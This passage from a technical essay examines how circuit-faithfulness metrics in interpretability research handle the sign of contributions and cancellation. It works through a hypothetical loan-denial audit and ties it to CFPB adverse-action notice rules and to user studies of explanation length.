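A later variant drops the sign at a different point. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, looked for circuits related to how useful a training example is. They wanted to count harmful effects as well as helpful ones, so they ranked edges by absolute score and measured

$$\text{Abs-CPR} = \frac{|T_{\text{circuit}} - T_{\text{corrupt}}|}{|T_{\text{full}} - T_{\text{corrupt}}|},$$

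where $T$ is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. The corrupted input is the original with random noise added. This formula is the absolute value of ordinary faithfulness at one circuit size.

Taking the absolute value so late causes two problems. Suppose the corrupted response is 0 and the full response is 4. A circuit with a response of −4 pushes the model towards the wrong answer as strongly as the full model favours the right one, yet it gets a perfect Abs-CPR of 1. A circuit whose two edges contribute +5 and −5 gets an Abs-CPR of 0, because the contributions cancel before the absolute value is taken. Abs-CPR was meant to capture the total effect regardless of direction, and these cases show that it does not.

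Lee and colleagues found much higher values for their circuits than for random sets of edges. The values usually rose as they added edges, then levelled off or fell. They attribute the fall to less relevant connections, but adding opposing edges would also lower the value of a circuit that had overshot. Their ablation test better shows whether the edges matter. Disabling the top 250 edges, about 0.3% of the network, left almost no correlation between the examples' usefulness scores before and after. Disabling random edges left correlations of about 0.9. Neither test shows which edges support the answer.

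### Prompts with little behaviour to explain

A faithfulness near 1 over a whole data set can hide large errors on single prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined these errors on tasks such as choosing a singular or plural verb. They define the behaviour $Q$ as the change in the readout between the altered prompt and the original, and the error of a circuit as

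$$U = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}} \right| .$$

For one prompt in GPT-2 Small, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.267, but some larger circuits had errors of around 80. The researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging scores over prompts did not cause the larger errors.

The largest errors occurred where $Q_{\text{full}}$ was close to zero. Suppose a circuit leaves out one edge worth −0.4, so its behaviour exceeds the full behaviour by 0.4. The error is this gap divided by the full behaviour, so it is 0.1 when the full behaviour is 4, and 4 when the full behaviour is 0.1. In the real models, the gap tended to be larger on prompts where the full behaviour was larger. Wu and colleagues conclude that extreme errors come mostly from dividing by a small number rather than from badly chosen edges.

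Division explains only part of the higher error on prompts with little behaviour, since a circuit whose gap shrank in proportion to the behaviour would have the same error on every prompt. Wu and colleagues found that when the behaviour is larger, the scores of the strongest edges grow faster than those of the other edges. On prompts with little behaviour, the top edges therefore hold a smaller share of the total absolute score, and a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share. Cancellation could also contribute, because large opposing effects can produce a small net effect, but they did not test this separately.

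Combining prompts before dividing avoids the extreme values but allows errors to cancel. If the full model's behaviour is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 6 and 2, the ratio of the averages is 1, even though the ratio for each prompt is off by 0.5. An evaluation that pools prompts this way can give a good score to a circuit that doesn't match the model on either prompt.

A model can also use different edges for different wordings. On the verb task, GPT-2 Small's circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. The model also used different circuits for different templates of the Mary-and-John task. Mixing templates could cause part of the sign instability in the Technion results, since an edge might help with one wording and hurt with another. Some instability also comes from the scoring method. When Wu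 and colleagues replaced EAP-IG with a version that weights each slope by how much the edge's value changes at that step, the circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

### Small circuits and known circuits

Small circuits affect MIB's scores less than its ten circuit sizes suggest, because the areas use a linear scale. The circuit with half of all edges receives about 40% of the weight, and the full model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition, receives another 25%. All the circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer share about 7%. The results for random circuits confirm this weighting, since these circuits recover almost nothing until every edge is present and typically have a CPR near 0.25 and a CMD near 0.75.

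A method could therefore fail on the small circuits that people are most likely to study and still have an excellent CMD. If its circuits recovered nothing at 1% of the edges or below, and matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, its CMD would be 0.014. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that small circuits can be weak in practice. At 5% of the edges, 17 of 59 circuits found by basic attribution patching had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the kind of data used to find them, including four at or below zero.

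A faithful circuit can also contain the wrong edges, and checking for this requires a model whose circuit is already known. MIB includes one such model, trained to solve the Mary-and-John task in a prescribed way, and measures how well each method ranks the true edges above the others. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing should give about 0.5. One version of EAP-IG scores 0.81. Replacing each edge's value and measuring the actual effect scores only 0.28, although this method has the best CPR on GPT-2 in the original comparison. Mueller and colleagues give one result per method, so this test does not compare signed with absolute ranking.

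*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) mainly measures how well methods recover known edges, and it chooses between raw and absolute scores for each method on validation data, which treats the sign as a setting to tune. Choosing by faithfulness instead would be risky, because in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which also used models with known circuits, the worse of two candidates sometimes scored better on faithfulness, even when both had the same size and came from the same method. A low CMD is thus good evidence that a set of edges jointly reproduces the readout, and MIB supports absolute ranking for that purpose. But a low CMD is not evidence that each negative edge in the set opposes the answer in the full model.

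## How an audit can report sign and cancellation

Auditors can avoid many of these errors by reporting a few more numbers and explaining what they mean. Researchers already take each step below in some form, usually in separate studies, but combining them into one procedure is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Step | Existing practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Name the readout and the sign convention | Circuit papers define both, but in conflicting ways | State in words what a minus sign means |
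| Report positive mass, opposing mass and net | Oskin reports such totals for language models | Include them in every audit |
| Remove supporting and opposing groups separately and together | Wang did this with writers and cancellers | Do it whenever the opposing mass is large |
| Check signs across resamples, positions and tasks | *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* resamples prompts to filter edges | Report an unstable sign as unknown |
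| Set each input's attribution beside its own association with the target | Standard advice in regression, where structure coefficients serve a similar purpose | Do the same for other kinds of model |
| State the causal assumptions | Standard in causal inference | Name the change whose effect the explanation should predict |

### A loan application with a large correction

Suppose a lender's language model reads loan applications and answers "deny" or "approve". Late payments count towards denial. But people with many accounts have more chances to miss a payment, so the model subtracts a correction for the number of accounts.

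An auditor examines one applicant who has many accounts and many late payments. The readout is the logit of "deny" minus the logit of "approve", so a positive contribution pushes towards denial. To keep the arithmetic simple, an average application has a readout of zero. The auditor sorts the model's components into four groups by the part of the application they respond to.

| Group | Contribution |
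|---|---|
| Late payments | +4.0 |
| Number of accounts | −3.2 |
| Length of residence | +0.3 |
| Time in current job | −0.1 |

The positive mass is 4.3, the opposing mass is 3.3 and the net is 1.0, so the cancellation ratio is 3.3. If the model can give only these two answers, a net of 1.0 means a 73% probability of denial.

For an unsigned chart, the auditor would divide each contribution's absolute value by the sum of all four absolute values. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines a feature's share this way and uses the shares to measure how complex an explanation is. If all four contributions were positive, the shares and the complexity would be the same, but the readout would be 7.6 and denial almost certain.

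| Report | Contents | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned chart | 53%, 42%, 4% and 1% | Late payments and the number of accounts both led to the denial |
| Net only | 1.0 towards denial | The decision was close, and no single factor mattered much |
| Full report | +4.3 and −3.3, net 1.0 | One strong reason for denial, mostly offset by a correction |

The difference matters if the lender later trains the model on new data and this weakens the correction. The table assumes that nothing else changes.

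| Strength of the correction | Its contribution | Net | Probability of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 75% | −2.4 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 50% | −1.6 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 0% | 0 | 4.2 | 99% |

Halving the accounts group's correction would move some applicants from approval to denial. For example, if late payments contributed +2.5 instead of +4.0, the net would be −0.5 and the model would approve the loan. With the correction halved, the net would rise to 1.1 and the model would deny it. A reader of the unsigned chart would expect the opposite, because the chart makes the accounts group look like a cause of denials. The net-only report omits the group. In a real model other components might compensate, so the auditor should test the prediction by scaling down the group's output and rerunning the model.

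### What a minus sign means

Published methods differ in the sign they give the same effect. In attribution patching, for example, Hanna and colleagues take a component's value on the altered input minus its value on the original, so an edge that supports the answer gets a negative score. Edin and colleagues subtract in the other order, so the same edge gets a positive score. If the altered input is an average application, the late-payments group would score about −4.0 by the first formula and +4.0 by the second.

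Hanna and colleagues describe an edge's effect as how much performance decreases when the edge is corrupted, which would be positive for a supporting edge. Their formula gives the opposite sign. This doesn't affect their circuits, because they rank edges by absolute value. But the edges that most strongly oppose the answer would come first if an auditor used the formula to rank edges from highest to lowest.

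The choice of readout can also reverse the signs. If the readout were "approve" minus "deny", the loan example would have a net of −1.0 and an opposing mass of 4.3, and its cancellation ratio would change from 3.3 to −4.3. Measuring the readout in the direction of the model's decision avoids this, because the net is then positive.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses labels that are easy to misread. The study covers Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov removed one internal feature at a time and measured how features in later layers changed. The main experiment, with 120 features and 200 cells, produced 52,116 edges, 80.1% of which the study calls inhibitory.

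That study measures an effect as the later feature's activity after the earlier feature is removed minus its activity before. A negative value means that the later feature became less active without the earlier one, which would ordinarily count as support. Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory but also interprets them as later features depending on information from earlier ones. Kendiukhov calls the remaining edges excitatory and explains them as cases where removing a feature releases a later one from suppression. In the usual terminology, about 80% of the edges are excitatory and 20% inhibitory. For example, one "inhibitory" edge connects a DNA repair feature to a DNA damage response feature, and Kendiukhov writes that the first drives the second. Someone who read only the abstract's "65–89% inhibitory dominance" across four experiments could easily get the finding backwards.

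Some of the remaining 20% may not be suppression inside the model either. The features come from a second network that keeps only the 32 strongest at each position. If one feature drops out of the top 32, another takes its place and appears to have been released from suppression.

### Checking the totals and the signs

Positive and opposing mass depend on how finely the auditor divides the model. If the accounts group contained components that contributed +1.8 and −5.0, counting them separately would raise the opposing mass from 3.3 to 5.1 and leave the net at 1.0. A report should therefore name the unit it uses, and an auditor should compare cancellation ratios only between analyses that use the same unit. The ratio is also unstable when the net is small. If late payments contributed 3.1 instead of 4.0, the net would fall to 0.1 and the ratio would rise from 3.3 to 33.

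Estimated contributions may not add up to the readout. Edin and colleagues give an example from attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. With an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the product is 12 × 15, or 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the change once through each quantity. If an error like this doubled the late-payments score, the contributions would sum to 5.0 for a readout of 1.0. Printing the measured readout next to the sum would reveal the mismatch.

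Random error also inflates both masses. Suppose an auditor estimates the effects of another 1,000 components that do nothing, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01. Together, these errors would add about 4 to the positive mass and 4 to the opposing mass, more than doubling the latter, but would usually change the net by only about 0.3.

An auditor can remove groups to test whether the contributions mean what they appear to. The table shows the expected changes in the readout for two cases. In the first, the two large groups act independently. In the second, the accounts group works by erasing 80% of what the late-payments group writes.

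| Group removed | Independent groups | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| Number of accounts | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Both | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Removing only the accounts group, or only the pair, would not distinguish these cases. If removing the late-payments group lowered the readout by just 0.8, the auditor would have to reconsider the label "number of accounts", because the group with that label would be responding to the late-payments signal. A backup component could produce a similar result, so the auditor would also need to check which contributions had changed.

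Next, the auditor should check whether each sign is stable. Kendiukhov kept an edge only if the effect had the same sign in more than 70% of cells, which still allows the opposite sign in up to 59 of 200 cells. The sign filter in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* is also lenient, and becomes more lenient with more resamples. It is simpler to report the share of resamples with each sign. If the contribution of time in the current job ranged from −0.4 to +0.2, the report should call its direction unknown.

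A sign can also change for a good reason. For an applicant with few accounts, the same correction would push towards denial, perhaps contributing +1.5. The label "opposes denial" is therefore right for the first applicant but would be wrong as a general description of the group.

### Associations and causal assumptions

For each input, the auditor also needs to know its relationship to the target, which here is whether borrowers default. The attribution's sign depends on whether the applicant's value is above or below average, so the auditor should compare that sign with the direction that the input's association with default would suggest for that value. The correlations below are invented for illustration.

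| Input | Applicant's value | Correlation with default | Direction this suggests | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Above average | +0.30 | Denial | +4.0 |
| Number of accounts | Above average | 0.00 | None | −3.2 |
| Length of residence | Below average | −0.10 | Denial | +0.3 |
| Time in current job | Above average | −0.05 | Approval | −0.1 |

Only the number of accounts has a large attribution and no association with default, as expected of a suppressor. But two real effects that cancel could also produce this lack of association, as with intelligence among the factory workers. To call the input a correction, the auditor has to assume that the number of accounts affects how many late payments a person has, but does not otherwise affect the risk of default.

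A lender usually observes repayment only for people whose loans it approved, so using its records to describe all applicants requires a second assumption, that the correlations are the same in both groups. If approval depended on both late payments and the number of accounts, these two features could be related differently among borrowers than among all applicants, and their correlations with default could differ too. Auditors should state which group the correlations describe.

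The audit should also state what kind of change the explanation is meant to predict. If the applicant closed half of the accounts, the past late payments would stay on record but the correction would shrink. The model would then be more likely to deny the loan, even if the applicant's risk of default had not changed.

### Reasons for denying credit

The direction of a contribution can affect what a rejected credit applicant learns, because US law requires lenders to explain denials. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that denies consumer credit must generally state specific reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. The reasons must include the principal ones for the denial, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

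The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who just passed. Both methods keep the sign. In the loan example, the applicant falls 4.0 below the average of all applicants on late payments and 0.3 below it on length of residence. The number of accounts is 3.2 above the average, so it cannot be a reason for denial. A lender who took the top two factors from an unsigned chart would still list it, and the applicant might respond by closing accounts.

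The choice of comparison group can change the sign of a small contribution. Compared with all applicants, time in the current job counts 0.1 in the applicant's favour. If people who just passed averaged 0.4 on the same scale, the applicant would be 0.3 below them, and time in the current job could count as a minor reason for rejection.

The notice doesn't have to state a direction. According to the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short. An applicant given the reason "number of accounts" may therefore not know whether the number was too high or too low.

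The commentary also says that lenders must disclose the actual reasons even if an applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. For the applicant with few accounts, the missing correction could be a principal reason for denial. The lender would then have to disclose it, even though that input would get no importance under the statistical association property. The rule here is closer to the view that an explanation should describe what the model uses.

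In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on such notices, one about credit decisions based on complex algorithms and one about sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The rule still requires creditors to give the principal reasons for a denial. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists three major changes, none of which concerns reasons for denial.

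Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and let them correct inaccuracies. Such a list would help an applicant find a wrong number of accounts, but by itself it would not show whether the correct number would help or hurt their chances.

### Costs and the risk of saying too much

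The extra tests take time. Kendiukhov's main experiment removed only one feature at a time and took 24,776 model runs over 7.5 hours. Testing every pair of the 120 features on the same 200 cells would take about 1.4 million runs, or 18 days at that speed. Testing a few groups chosen in advance takes much less time, but it can miss features in the same group whose effects oppose each other. The last two steps also require data on real outcomes and someone who understands how the inputs affect one another.

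A more serious objection is that people may understand a longer report less well. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer explanations took more time to use and were less satisfying, but had little effect on accuracy. Participants were told to avoid mistakes, which may have hidden a difference. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), people who received every available explanation were the worst at predicting what an AI player would do at three of the decision points in a game, and people who received none were the best. These were selected points, not an average over the whole game.

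Detail can also make people worse at noticing errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants used a model's predictions to estimate apartment prices. Those who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct its large mistakes. A later analysis of two of the experiments found that people who saw all the workings of a model with eight inputs did worst on several measures. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence.

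Readers often want the extra detail. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020), 18 of the 19 people who commented on the benefits of additional explanations said the explanations provided more information. Of the 21 who commented on problems, 15 mentioned the mental effort and 7 said extra explanations could distract from the most important factors.

Signs may be easier to understand than interactions between inputs. Machine-learning practitioners who tested the display in *FINCH* (2025) agreed that it distinguished positive from negative contributions, but all struggled with the part that showed interactions. People without a machine-learning background may find even signed charts difficult. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, experts found SHAP plots confusing, and two thought the plots could mislead.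 But one participant said customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the wider evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed. None of these results compares reports with and without opposing mass, so the benefit to readers of including it is untested. A reasonable compromise is to begin with a short statement and put the tables in an appendix. For the loan applicant, the statement could read: "The model favoured denial by 1.0. Late payments added 4.0, and a correction for having many accounts took away 3.2. Without that correction, the model would have favoured denial by about 4.2."
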